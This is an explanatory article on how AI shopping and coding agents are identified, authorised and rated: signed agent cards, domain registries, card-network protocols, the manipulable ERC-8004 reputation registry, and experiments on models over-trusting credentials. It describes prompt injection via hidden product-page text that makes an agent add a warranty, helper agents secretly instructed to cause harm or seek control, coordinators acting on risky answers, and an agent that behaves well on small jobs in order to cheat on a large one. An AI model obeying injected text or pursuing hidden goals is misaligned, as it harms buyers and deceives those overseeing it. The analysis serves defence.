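The supplier's sales agent publishes an agent card listing its address and skills. The card follows the format of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025 to let agents from different companies work together. According to specification.website's *A2A Agent Cards*, a signature on the card is optional. If the card is signed, the shopping agent's software puts the card's contents in a standard order and verifies the signature with the public key identified in it, a procedure the Agentic AI Foundation describes in detail. The check fails if anyone has changed the card's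 contents since the supplier signed it. Without this protection, according to AG2's *Card Signing*, someone could alter the card to send the shopping agent to another address, remove a login requirement or add skills the sales agent lacks.

An impostor can also create a key, sign a false card with it and publish the key on their own website, and the signature would be mathematically valid. The buyer's software therefore needs a policy on which signers to accept, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* advises, and a supplier the buyer has never dealt with may not be among them.

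The Agent Name Service (ANS), the scheme that ties agents to web domains, links the key to an operator. Its registrar issues a separate certificate for each numbered version of the agent. The minimum registration requires only a domain, a version number, an address for the agent and a certificate request, so an impostor could register an agent under a lookalike domain, although Courtney and colleagues present ANS as a defence against such impostors. ANS protects the buyer if her agent already has the supplier's real domain, perhaps from an old invoice, or if it requires evidence of which company owns the domain. Operators can supply a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a company whatever domains it uses, but ANS does not require one.

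Next, the supplier has to decide whether to deal with the shopping agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay require agents to register, and each network publishes its registered agents' public keys in a directory. The agent then signs its requests to the supplier. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for suppliers, verifies a request by finding the agent's key in the directory, checking the signature and reading a tag that distinguishes browsing from paying.

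Cloudflare also checks that the request is fresh. Each request carries a start time, an expiry time (an hour later in Lohe and Allen's example), and a nonce, which is a value the agent uses only once. If Cloudflare has recently seen the same nonce, it rejects the request as a copy. Without the nonce, a criminal who had recorded the printer order could resend it within the hour, and the supplier might ship two printers.

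The supplier also wants to know that the buyer authorised the purchase. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, gives the supplier a signed record of the buyer's instructions. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, a buyer who is present approves the shopping cart herself. If the agent acts alone, the merchant receives enough information to decide whether to ask her to confirm further. The instructions can restrict the amount, merchants, items and payees.

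Finally, the merchant or the payment system compares the price with her $200 limit, so an order for $230 fails. But the limit caps her total loss at $200 only if the permission covers a single order. If the limit applies to each order separately, five $200 orders can pass and cost her $1,000.

| Check | What a pass shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the card | The holder of a certain key signed this exact card | The key may be an impostor's |
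| Domain | The sales agent's operator controls the domain | The domain may only resemble the supplier's |
| Card network's directory | A registered agent's key signed the request | Someone may have hijacked the agent |
| Time window and nonce | The request is recent and is not a copy | The order may be a mistake |
| User's permission | The buyer approved these terms | She may have approved them without reading |
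| Payment limit | The price is within her limit | The printer may be worth much less |

### What can go wrong when every check passes

None of these checks shows that:

- the shopping agent is competent. It may choose a printer that does not work with the buyer's computer.
- the shopping agent is still following her instructions. Hidden text on a product page could tell visiting agents to add a $40 warranty, and the agent would sign the larger order with its genuine key.
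- the sales agent will act as its card says. The supplier may list returns among the agent's skills and then program it to refuse them.

Narrow permission can make a hijacking easier to detect. Suppose a supplier plants hidden text that gets a buyer's agent to add a $40 warranty to an order for a $150 printer. If the buyer's signed instructions allow only a printer, anyone who compares them with the order will notice the warranty, but if they allow anything up to $200 from that supplier, the order complies. The supplier has no reason to make the comparison, so the payment network or the buyer's own software would have to do it.

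In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit security flaws or use forgotten credentials to give itself more. They also doubt that constant human approval is the answer, because people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" automatically. The record then shows consent that the user never considered. A merchant who sees proof of permission has good evidence that the user clicked, but weaker evidence that she understood what she was buying.

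### Four kinds of scheme compared

The main schemes cover different parts of a purchase. KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) focuses on whom an agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do.

| Scheme | Ties the agent to | User's permission | Freshness | Payment limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A signed card | The holder of a key | Not covered | A stored copy keeps its valid signature | Not covered |
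| Agent Name Service | A domain, and optionally a company | Travels in a separate token | Anyone can look up the registration's status | Not covered |
| KYA-OS | A cryptographic identifier and a human user | A signed delegation with a stated scope | Revocation from the second of three levels | Any that the delegation states |
| Visa and Mastercard | An entry in the network's directory | A link to the consumer | Time window and nonce | In the signed instructions under Verifiable Intent |

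A2A guarantees the least of these schemes. Version 1.0 lets developers sign agent cards and recommends that clients verify any signature they find. Because signing is optional, a missing signature is only weak evidence of dishonesty. The signature is part of the card, so clients can verify a card they get from a directory, but a two-year-old copy can pass the same check as a current one.

ANS is still at the draft stage. The April 2026 version of Courtney and colleagues' draft was due to expire in October. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch the service, and ANS has since become one of its project series. According to the project's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents* (Agent Name Service), the specifications are under active development, and applications must still set what an identified agent may do.

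Under the draft, the operator declares what the agent does and gives each new version a number. A public log records which version the operator declared and when, and nobody can alter it afterwards without detection. A monitoring service compares the agent's domain records, card and interface descriptions with the log, but does not examine the code that is running. It's FOSS's *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS* promised more, telling readers that they would be able to check what an agent is "cleared to do" and whether anything in its code had changed.

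The log would therefore not alert a buyer if an audited supplier replaced its model without registering a new version, though it would help an investigator show afterwards that the supplier had not declared the change. Courtney and colleagues leave to future work the problem of proving which code is running.

The names of the verification levels in ANS could also mislead people, because someone who sees "Gold" next to an agent's name could reasonably think it was a grade for the agent. Courtney and colleagues explain that a level describes what the client checked, so two clients can reach different levels for the same agent. At Bronze, the client checks an ordinary certificate. Silver adds a comparison with a fingerprint of the certificate in the domain's own records, and Gold adds a check of the public log.

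ANS leaves audits and records of behaviour to outside organisations, which can combine them with the identity data in a numerical trust rating. Even a careless operator can raise the identity and integrity parts of that rating by buying a stricter certificate and publishing a fuller card. A rating that shows its parts separately would let a buyer see this, but in a single total, high scores for identity and integrity could hide poor conduct.

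KYA-OS began at Vouched, a company that sells identity verification. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) reports that Vouched donated the specification in March 2026 and that a task force is refining it and building prototypes. Agents use decentralized identifiers, which their owners control with cryptographic keys rather than through a central register, and carry signed statements of what a user has allowed them to do. The foundation claims that early demonstrations verified which agent was acting, who the buyer was and what permission the agent had, which are the attributes the scheme is built to check. It also claims that the scheme makes commerce more secure for merchants. This is plausible for impersonation, but the demonstrations don't show how often legitimate-looking purchases go wrong.

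The three conformance levels in KYA-OS differ enough that a claim to support the standard could mislead if it doesn't specify the level. A company can reach the first level with its existing login system. The second level adds signed delegation and revocation, and the third adds a tamper-proof audit trail.

Visa makes the boldest claim, telling merchants in *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* that verifying the signature ensures that a request "comes from a trustworthy source". The signature can establish only that the request came from the holder of a registered key. Whether that holder is trustworthy depends on how Visa chooses whom to register. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets agents against standards of trust and reliability before issuing a key. If that vetting is strict, merchants have good reason to trust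 registered agents more than unknown ones, as visitors may have had with sites that carried BBBOnline's demanding privacy seal. But the signature cannot show that an agent still deserves the trust it earned when Visa vetted it.

Similarly, Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, the project's description for developers, begins with the question of whether an agent is "legitimate, trusted, and recognized". A directory lookup shows only that Visa recognises the agent. A merchant who takes it as proof of all three may drop other precautions. Cloudflare plans to make this easy with a rule, described by Lohe and Allen, that would automatically let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot protection and firewall rules. The rule would keep honest agents from being blocked by mistake, but it would also let through a registered agent that had been hijacked. A safer rule would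 exempt registered agents only from identity checks and still screen them for attacks.

The card networks' schemes are also still developing. In *Verifiable Intent*, Mastercard announced the open-source release of the specification of the same name, and Fintech News Singapore reported plans to build it into Agent Pay. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, received Verifiable Intent and Google's related Agent Payments Protocol as contributions. One of its working groups is turning them into common specifications for purchases by agents. Another is working on how users delegate authority to an agent and how services can tell the agent's actions from the user's, according to the Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*.

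### A public registry with 173,473 entries

These schemes are too new or too closed for outsiders to judge how well their signals work in practice. ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents, is an exception because it keeps its records on blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone can read. Anyone can add an entry without approval. The standard provides for three registries, covering identities, client feedback and independent checks of agents' work.

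Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record on the three busiest blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They also downloaded the files in which operators describe their agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
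| Valid file with a declared service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 entries (7%) had a valid file that declared a service endpoint, the address where a client can reach the agent. Declaring an endpoint does not show that the agent does good work.

Many of the other entries are placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 15,607 of them. Some are innocent, since a company may reserve identities to hand out later. For example, an account linked to the Nookplot platform transferred 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it had registered on Base. But most agents that received a file after registration did so within a day, so entries that stay empty for longer are unlikely to become working agents. The descriptions are also repetitive. Xiong and colleagues found usable text for 98,702 agents, but only 14,530 distinct texts.

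An empty registry entry poses little risk of fraud to buyers, because they have no way to hire the agent. It is more likely to mislead investors and developers who treat the number of registrations as a measure of how many agents are active.

### Four conditions for a usable reputation score

The feedback registry comes closer to showing what buyers care about, which is how an agent has treated earlier clients. It held about 155,000 records by May 2026. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions a score must meet to serve as a trust signal. The registry's score, a plain average, met none of them.

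Ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale before they can be meaningfully averaged. ERC-8004 lets reviewers enter almost any number under any label, because its designers wanted one registry to hold many kinds of information. Some entries are marks out of 5 or out of 100, others mean yes or no, and 730 on Base record revenue. If an agent has a quality rating of 95 and a revenue entry of 1,605, its average is 850, which measures neither quality nor revenue. Using only entries with the same label does not always solve the problem, because reviewers on Ethereum entered both marks out of 5 and marks out of 100 under "review".

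The score must also resist manipulation by a few reviewers. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating can move the average to any target *t*:

new rating = (n + 1) × t − n × m

If an agent has four ratings averaging 60, a single rating of 210 raises the average to 90. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

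Limiting ratings to 100 would stop such extreme entries, but an attacker could still add several perfect ones. The number needed to reach a target is

n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t),

rounded up. The agent with four ratings averaging 60 would need 12. Most real agents have so little feedback that the attack is easier. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. A median instead of an average would be harder to move, because an attacker would have to supply about half of all the ratings to control it.

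The third condition is that each rating reflects a real transaction. Reviewers can attach proof of payment or a link to the task, but at least 98.7% of the records on every blockchain had neither. Reviewers might have paid and left out the proof, so Xiong and colleagues looked for payments on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent anyone the kind of payment that agents usually accept.

The last condition is that manipulating a score must cost more than it can earn. An attacker pays only the fee for recording a rating. The median cost of pushing an agent's score across 90 was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. On Base, the median agent with identifiable payments had received 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of the attack. Because 70 cents is still very little money, a buyer who trusted a typical score would have had little to lose. The design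 becomes more dangerous as agents handle larger sums, because the fee does not rise with the amount.

The ERC-8004 specification warns that an average of all ratings is open to abuse. Buyers are meant to choose which reviewers to count, or to use outside services that do so for them. But a buyer who knows no honest reviewers cannot make that choice, and the reviewer reputation system the designers had in mind does not exist yet.

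### Reviewers with the same source of money

The registry forbids owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only the account address, so an owner can open a new account, put a few cents in it and leave a perfect rating. Accounts that pose as different people but have the same controller are called Sybils. To find them, Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer's account and grouped reviewers who had the same source.

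| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The last row gives the share of rated agents that lose their entire reputation when the flagged ratings are removed. Across the three blockchains, this happened to 28,425 of 34,461 rated agents, or 82%. Ethereum did better than its percentage of flagged reviewers suggests, because those reviewers wrote less than half of the feedback.

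A shared source of funds is good evidence that accounts are coordinated, but not proof. Two strangers who use the same payment service could also receive their first funds from one account, so the exact percentages depend on how well the method separates such cases. The reviewers' behaviour supports the general finding. Accounts in the largest groups worked through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which looks more like the work of a program than of satisfied customers.

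Among agents with both unflagged feedback and feedback flagged as suspicious, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A buyer on BNB Smart Chain could therefore have trusted some agents too little.

The third registry should provide the strongest evidence of good work. For instance, a validator could repeat an agent's task or check a cryptographic proof that the agent had run the right program. During the study, nobody had deployed it on any of the three main networks. Buyers could see identities and ratings, which cost almost nothing to produce, but they couldn't see any independent checks of an agent's work.

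Xiong and colleagues propose several changes to the registry but have not tested them. The registry could hide entries without a working description, fix a scale for each label and replace the average with a median. It could also require proof of payment, limit the influence of reviewers who share a funder and make a rating cost more when it has more effect. Proof of payment would be a weak defence without the limit on shared funders, because an owner who pays their own agent from a second account gets the money back. Dishonest operators would also adapt to these changes.

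The study measures how reliable the signals are, but not how much anyone trusted them. Most of the research on freelance platforms did the reverse. If buyers ignored ERC-8004 scores, the scores caused no trust inflation, however easy they were to fake. The study also does not show that the agents were bad, since an agent with only fake reviews may still do excellent work. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that manipulation caused anyone a loss.

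### What identity is good for

An identity scheme can be worth having even if it reveals nothing about an agent's conduct. It helps mainly after something has gone wrong, when people need to know who acted, prevent a recurrence and recover their money.

Many people let their AI agents log in with the user's password. The bank or shop then cannot distinguish the agent from the user, and NIST warns that nobody can establish afterwards which of them acted. Many agents also use API keys or access tokens, which work for anyone who copies them. If an agent has its own identity and must prove that it holds a private key, a thief cannot impersonate it by copying its messages, and logs can record its actions separately from its owner's.

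Suppose the agent in the printer purchase added the $40 warranty without permission. The buyer can produce signed instructions that mention only a printer, and the supplier can produce an order with the agent's signature. Neither has to rely on the other's word, and the dispute moves to the company that operates the agent. According to Fintech News Singapore, Verifiable Intent lets the parties disclose only the details that a fraud check or dispute requires. The record does not prevent the unauthorized order, but it improves the buyer's chance of a refund.

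Purchases that pass through several agents are harder to trace. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes chains in which an agent depends on a model developer, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, while a person or institution remains the legal principal. Gong argues that checking whether an account had authorisation is no longer enough, because every economically important step has to stay within the principal's instructions. Signatures at each step would show who did what, but someone would still have to compare the steps with the instructions.

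Identity also makes revocation possible. If an ANS domain passes to a new operator, the registrar must revoke the earlier registration, and the draft sets a target of five minutes for making revoked certificates visible. Its revocation rules mostly cover identity changes, where the operator retires the agent, loses the domain or hands it to someone else. The draft leaves it to outside organisations that rate behaviour, and to merchants who use their ratings, to deal with an agent that cheats its customers.

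In ERC-8004, by contrast, an identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings belong to the token. The buyer gets a new payment address but keeps the old reputation, much like someone who rents a freelancer's account. The public ledger shows the sale, so a careful client could discount earlier ratings.

Accountability can also deter misconduct before it happens, which gives a merchant some reason to trust an identified agent more. In Kido and Ohtsubo's model of trading-card sales, a seller tells the truth when lying would lose them enough future business. An identity increases that loss if the operator cannot easily replace it. An operator who earns $40 from each unwanted warranty and can return under a new $10 domain loses little when an identity is revoked. If the identity belongs to a registered company with assets and a bank account, customers can sue the company and a card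 network can refuse to readmit it. The optional company identifier in ANS may therefore encourage good behaviour more than the extra cryptographic checks that separate Bronze from Gold.

Government work on these questions is at an early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of them. It is still taking comments and has not decided what the project will cover, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence).

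## AI agents that judge other agents by their labels

Identity schemes give AI agents signatures, cards and registry entries to read before they decide which other agents to hire, believe or pay. These agents are language models, so a credential reaches them as a few words among the rest of their input. Researchers can test a credential's effect by changing only those words, and can repeat the test thousands of times, which is much harder with human shoppers or clients.

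### How a coordinating model picks its helpers

Coding assistants increasingly split a job among several models. A coordinating model reads the user's request, picks helpers from a list, assigns the work and decides which answer to use. Before any work comes back, the coordinator may have little information about a helper beyond its listed model name. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TrustFork to measure how much such a list affects the coordinator's decisions.

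In every task, the coordinator can choose from four helpers. Three work in the user's interest, while the fourth has private instructions to ignore risks, do something harmful or seek more control. The coordinator can't change files itself, so every change goes through a helper it has chosen. Depending on the task, the list of helpers identifies them only by letter, or gives their model name, their tier (top-of-the-range or cheaper) or whether they belong to the coordinator's own model family. Some lists are accurate, but in others the researchers have switched the labels without changing the models behind them.

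Mao and colleagues ran the benchmark's 1,890 tasks on 16 systems. Each system combined one of eight coordinating models with one of three software environments. The table covers the environment in which they tested all eight models.

| Share of tasks | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator obtained the risky answer | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky helper received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
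| Its answer became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its answer determined what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The large jump in the first row may partly reflect how the benchmark assigns labels. In a mixed line-up with one helper from the coordinator's family, reversing the labels gives the other three the family label. A risky helper in a random position would carry that label 25% of the time with true labels and 75% with reversed ones, very close to the reported figures. In the last row, which matters most to the user, reversing the labels added about seven percentage points.

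The line-up of models may also have differed between the two columns. Each of the 30 scenarios has 63 tasks, one for every combination of seven ways to show identity, three kinds of risky instruction and three rules on how many helpers to consult. Each task uses only one of four line-ups, so tasks with true labels may have different helpers from tasks with reversed labels.

Other results still point to a real preference for the coordinator's own model family. In mixed line-ups, the helper from that family received a share of the tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split. When the researchers swapped the model names of two helpers, the share of tasks in which the risky helper received work rose from 64.2% to 79.1%. A coordinator may have good reason to prefer a familiar or more capable model, but a model's name doesn't show what private instructions someone has given it.

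Coordinators also tended to stick with their choice. They still acted on the risky answer in an average of 72.0% of cases across the 16 systems when another helper's evidence contradicted that answer. Labels can't be the only cause, because Mao and colleagues describe a run where the same thing happened with all identities hidden.

### Safety credentials and wrong answers

A credential can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room had given it. The researchers tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on nine sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers showed it the question again with answers they had written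 in advance for seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option.

The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the majority's wrong answer. Without labels, the rate was 13.3%, compared with about 32% for the people in Asch's study.

Soffer and colleagues then labelled the participants as having or lacking a safety credential, which was either an outside audit or safety training. The only support for the credential was a sentence in the model's instructions and a label beside each answer. In some versions, the model was also told whether it held the credential itself.

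| What the model learned about itself | Wrong majority without the credential | Wrong majority with the credential | With the credential, plus one correct dissenter without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds the credential | 2.9% | 23.5% | 35.8% |
| Nothing | 6.2% | 19.6% | 28.6% |
| It lacks the credential | 11.8% | 18.9% | 23.8% |

The middle row shows the effect of the credential alone, which raised conformity by about six percentage points, from 13.3% to 19.6%. Telling the model that it shared the credential added another four points. Models also favoured their own group when the groups were arbitrary. Models assigned to "Group Blue" conformed 16.4% of the time when the wrong majority was also blue and 4.2% when it was green.

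The questions tested knowledge of science and skill at logic puzzles, which the safety credential did not cover. The model had already found the right answer alone, and the other participants gave no reasons for theirs. Both facts count against relying on the credential here, even though it might be reasonable to guess that developers who pay for a safety audit also build more accurate systems.

In Asch's study, a single dissenter who gave the correct answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. With unlabelled participants, one such dissenter made no significant difference to the models. When the majority held the credential and the dissenter did not, the dissenter's correct answer made the models more likely to answer incorrectly. A dissenter who held the credential did not have this effect.

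Soffer and colleagues conclude that the models rejected the correct answer along with the participant who gave it. The dissenter may instead have made the credential more noticeable, since a single "unaudited" label stands out among six "audited" ones, while all seven labels are the same in a unanimous group. Adding an unaudited participant who agrees with the majority would help separate these explanations. If conformity rose just as much, the contrast between the labels would be the more likely cause.

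The majority in this experiment was always wrong, so any deference to it counted as an error. Among real agents, seven audited systems that agree may usually be right, and deferring to them would then work well. Nor is the 2.9% in the table evidence of good judgment, since a model that dismisses uncredentialed participants would also dismiss them when they are right. To measure trust inflation, researchers would need to know how often credentialed majorities are correct.

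Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% when no labels were shown. It also reduced the difference between how often they followed their own group and another group from 9.1 percentage points to 2.4. Soffer and colleagues describe this as neutralising the group effects, although the remaining difference was statistically significant.

The paper tested step-by-step reasoning only with group labels such as blue and green, not with safety credentials. The figures of 23.5% and 35.8% therefore apply to models that answered immediately. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, which is small to mid-sized by current standards, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026. The results matter most for systems that save money by giving simple decisions to small models that answer without reasoning.

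### Proof of identity and permission to approve

Payment agents have to decide whether to act on a message as well as whether to believe it. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models messages such as one claiming that someone had approved a $100 expense. The model could request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task had two versions that looked identical to the model, but the claim was true in one and false in the other.

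In a test with 24 tasks, some messages came with authenticated delegation, which is proof of who sent the message and that the sender had authority to approve the action. Claude Sonnet 5 acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when messages had this proof than when they were unsigned, and Nemotron 3 Super did so 33 to 38 points more often. Both models also acted on true claims more often, by about the same amount. The proof made them rely more on the messages but didn't help them tell true claims from false ones.

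The similar increases are weak evidence about the models' judgment, because nobody could have distinguished two identical messages. Whether the added reliance was excessive depends on how often authorised senders are right. Suppose authentication leads an agent to pay 40 more claims out of every 100. If half of all claims are false, as in the experiment, 20 of those payments are mistakes. At a company where 98% of authenticated approvals are correct, fewer than one of the 40 would be a mistake on average.

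Zhu and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 60 tasks and three models, in which the proof of identity gave no authority to approve anything. The table shows how often each model acted on false claims.

| Model | Unsigned claim | Claim with verified identity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50.0% | 0% |

The different results of the two tests make sense because authentication shows who sent a message, while authorization settles what that sender may do. Proof that a payment order came from the finance director gives a bank clerk a reason to pay, but proof that it came from a trainee doesn't. The delegation test supplied proof of both identity and authority, so its increase of 33 to 42 points can't be attributed to identity alone. The two tests also used different tasks, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly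 comparable.

Even the identity test gives only limited evidence. Llama acted on nearly every unsigned claim, so its rate could hardly rise. Claude's rate had room to rise, and its result suggests that identity alone did not lead it to act. Nemotron became more cautious, but its action on true claims also fell by 57 points, so it had not become better at spotting false ones. It also acted on 83.3% of claims with irrelevant technical details, compared with 50.0% of plain ones, so it may have been reacting to the form of the message rather than the identity in it.

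Llama did take account of a credential's limits when the message stated them. When the message showed that the proof was out of date or covered something else, Llama acted on false claims 51.7 percentage points less often than when it saw a verified identity.

Agents can also treat a signature as support for a claim it does not cover. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found that agents relied on a false claim in 69 of 72 cases when it came with the publisher's valid signature, and in all 72 when it did not. Half the replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

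### Badges in online shops

Shopping agents read the same pages as people do, including badges such as "Best Seller" and "Overall Pick". *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) presents ACES, a mock online shop for studying how AI agents choose among products. The shop randomly varies the page layout, product details and badges.

According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents respond differently to "sponsored" labels and to platform endorsements. This is sensible in principle, because a sponsored label discloses that a seller has paid for a better position, while an endorsement expresses the platform's opinion of the product. *Selective Elicitation* adds that such studies measure what the agent picks, not how much the buyer benefits.

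In a real shop, best sellers may be better than average, so an agent that favours them may serve its user well. ACES assigns its badges at random, so it can't show whether this is true. Most experiments on human buyers have the same limitation.

Agents might eventually need badges less than people do. Few eBay buyers opened sellers' profile pages, but an agent could read hundreds of them before each purchase. It would lose some of that advantage if its developer capped the number of pages to save money.

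### Hiding identities, proving them and checking the work

If models pay too much attention to names, two possible remedies are hiding the names and verifying them. Mao and colleagues tried both in TrustFork, using Minimax-M3 as the only coordinating model. To hide identities, their software replaced each helper's description with a letter and removed model names from the helper's answers. To verify identities, it checked the model behind each helper against a trusted list, reported the result to the coordinator, and blocked any helper that did not match.

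The researchers also tested a rule requiring a helper to inspect the current state of the files before each change. An AI judge then rated how safe the final result was, and they converted its ratings into a harm score from 0 (safest) to 100.

| Software environment | No remedy | Identities hidden | Identities proved | Check before each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
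| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Harm rose in all three environments when the software proved the helpers' identities. Mao and colleagues argue that the proof made the label more credible while leaving the risky helper in place. The verification was partial because the software correctly confirmed which model each helper ran but did not check the private instructions that created the danger.

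The evidence for the increase is modest. One step on the judge's scale is worth 20 points, so the 6.5-point rise under OpenCode is about a third of a step, and the 0.2-point rise under OpenClaw is negligible. Mao and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. If proving identities had no effect, the score would still rise in all three environments by chance about one time in eight. Proving identities also improved 11 of the 24 results (eight measures in each environment).

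Hiding identities improved 20 of the 24 results, and the coordinator missed fewer security risks. But the average harm score across the three environments fell only from 18.3 to 18.2, because harm rose slightly in two of them. Hiding identities therefore improved the system's process more than its task outcomes. It also raised the average time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 270 seconds.

An operator can hide a helper's name from the coordinator without losing accountability. The software in TrustFork recorded which model each letter stood for, and an operator could use such a record to trace a mistake. But the coordinator loses useful information when one helper is better suited to a job.

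The effect of mandatory checks depended heavily on the software environment. They improved six of the eight measures under OpenCode and Pi but only two under OpenClaw. An instruction to check the evidence helps little if the software doesn't deliver that evidence, and in the main experiment a safer answer had reached the coordinator in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode but only 20.0% under OpenClaw.

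Ordinary software can check payments and other well-defined actions. In another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Nemotron and Llama requested the action in more than half of the cases where the approval was invalid. The payment tool checked every signature itself and carried out none of these requests. Fixed rules determine whether a signature is valid, so the result did not depend on how persuasive the message was.

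Such a tool will still make a payment if an authorised person signs a false claim. Requiring two of three people to sign makes this harder, because an attacker then has to control two of them. But this rule can also make a model too hesitant. Claude Sonnet 5 went ahead on only 0.8% of true claims under it.

For questions without a fixed rule, Soffer and colleagues recommend, but did not test, having each agent commit to an answer before it sees the others'. Labels then could not affect any agent's first judgment, and agreement would be better evidence because the agents could not have copied each other. Warnings also need to be preserved, since *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that an "unverified" mark can disappear when models summarise information for one another.

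### Trust earned through a track record

Agents that work together repeatedly can judge one another by results instead of labels. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this kind of trust with a game. Four agents each know the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when one of them submits all four correct answers. To check a teammate's answer, an agent can spend one of its four coins to see the puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that submits a wrong answer dies. If nobody submits anything in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random.

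Three of the agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that set when it would be wrong. Chen compared agents that remembered earlier games with agents that didn't. If the agents with memory check less after a run of correct answers, the difference between the two groups measures trust.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a teammate who is always right | After one mistake in the first game |
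|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four more capable models checked roughly 60% to 85% less after seeing a reliable record. GPT-5.4 mini cut back less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The totals include checks on all teammates, so they measure trust in the team as well as in the scripted agent.

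When the scripted agent made a mistake in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned to checking as much as an agent without memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's total number of checks did not change. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed many more of their checks at the agent that had failed, whereas the two Claude models kept spreading theirs across the team. When the scripted agent failed only after three reliable games, both Claude models checked more than they did with a teammate that was always right.

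The timing of mistakes mattered as well as their number. After two mistakes in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at the scripted agent, compared with 24% when the two mistakes came several games apart. Two mistakes in a row could reasonably suggest a lasting fault, but the effect persisted through the reliable games that followed.

In this game, a safety credential would be a poor substitute for experience with a teammate. Past answers are direct evidence of whether the teammate solves such puzzles correctly, while a credential would be only indirect evidence. The agents also check answers themselves, so nobody can improve a teammate's record with fake reviews, as owners could in the public agent registry.

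Like a freelancer's ratings, a good record can go out of date or cover the wrong kind of work. An agent might also behave well on small jobs in order to cheat on a large one. The scripted agent's mistakes followed a fixed schedule, so the game did not test that strategy. A record is also no help at a first meeting, when a shopping agent most needs a way to judge a seller.

Checking less was often the right decision under the game's rules. An agent's score is the number of coins it has left if it escapes, and zero if it dies. Suppose an agent with four coins is ready to submit the password and doubts only one teammate's answer, which has a probability *q* of being wrong. Its expected score is 4(1 − *q*) without a check and 3 with one, so checking raises its score on average only if *q* is above 25%. The threshold is higher if checking delays the submission, because an agent may die while the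 team waits.

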